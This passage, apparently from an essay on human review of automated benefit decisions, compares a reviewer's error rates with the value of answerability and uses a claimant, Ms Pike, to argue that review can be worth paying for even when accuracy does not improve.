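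Such checks have to continue because people's habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old practice.

### Answerability without greater accuracy

If review does not reduce mistakes, its defenders can still argue that a person should answer for each decision. In the benefits office, following that argument barely changes the number of mistakes when the reviewer catches 40 per cent of the errors. If she catches only 20 per cent, having a person answer for every decision means 2.7 more mistakes a day, or 675 over 250 working days.

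It would also have to show that she could answer for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called *tracing*, under which responsibility for a system's behaviour requires a human who understood the system and could influence it. A reviewer who has 90 seconds and doesn't know how the software works does not meet that condition. A manager who answers for the whole system could meet it without adding 675 mistakes.

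However, a good reviewer can do some things a manager cannot. Suppose Ms Pike's officer had the time and authority to consider her case properly, but made as many mistakes over a year as the software did alone. Ms Pike could still ask the officer what had counted against her, point out that nobody had considered her risk of falling at night, and get an answer from someone who could restore her hours. That is a good reason to pay for review even if the error rate stays the same.
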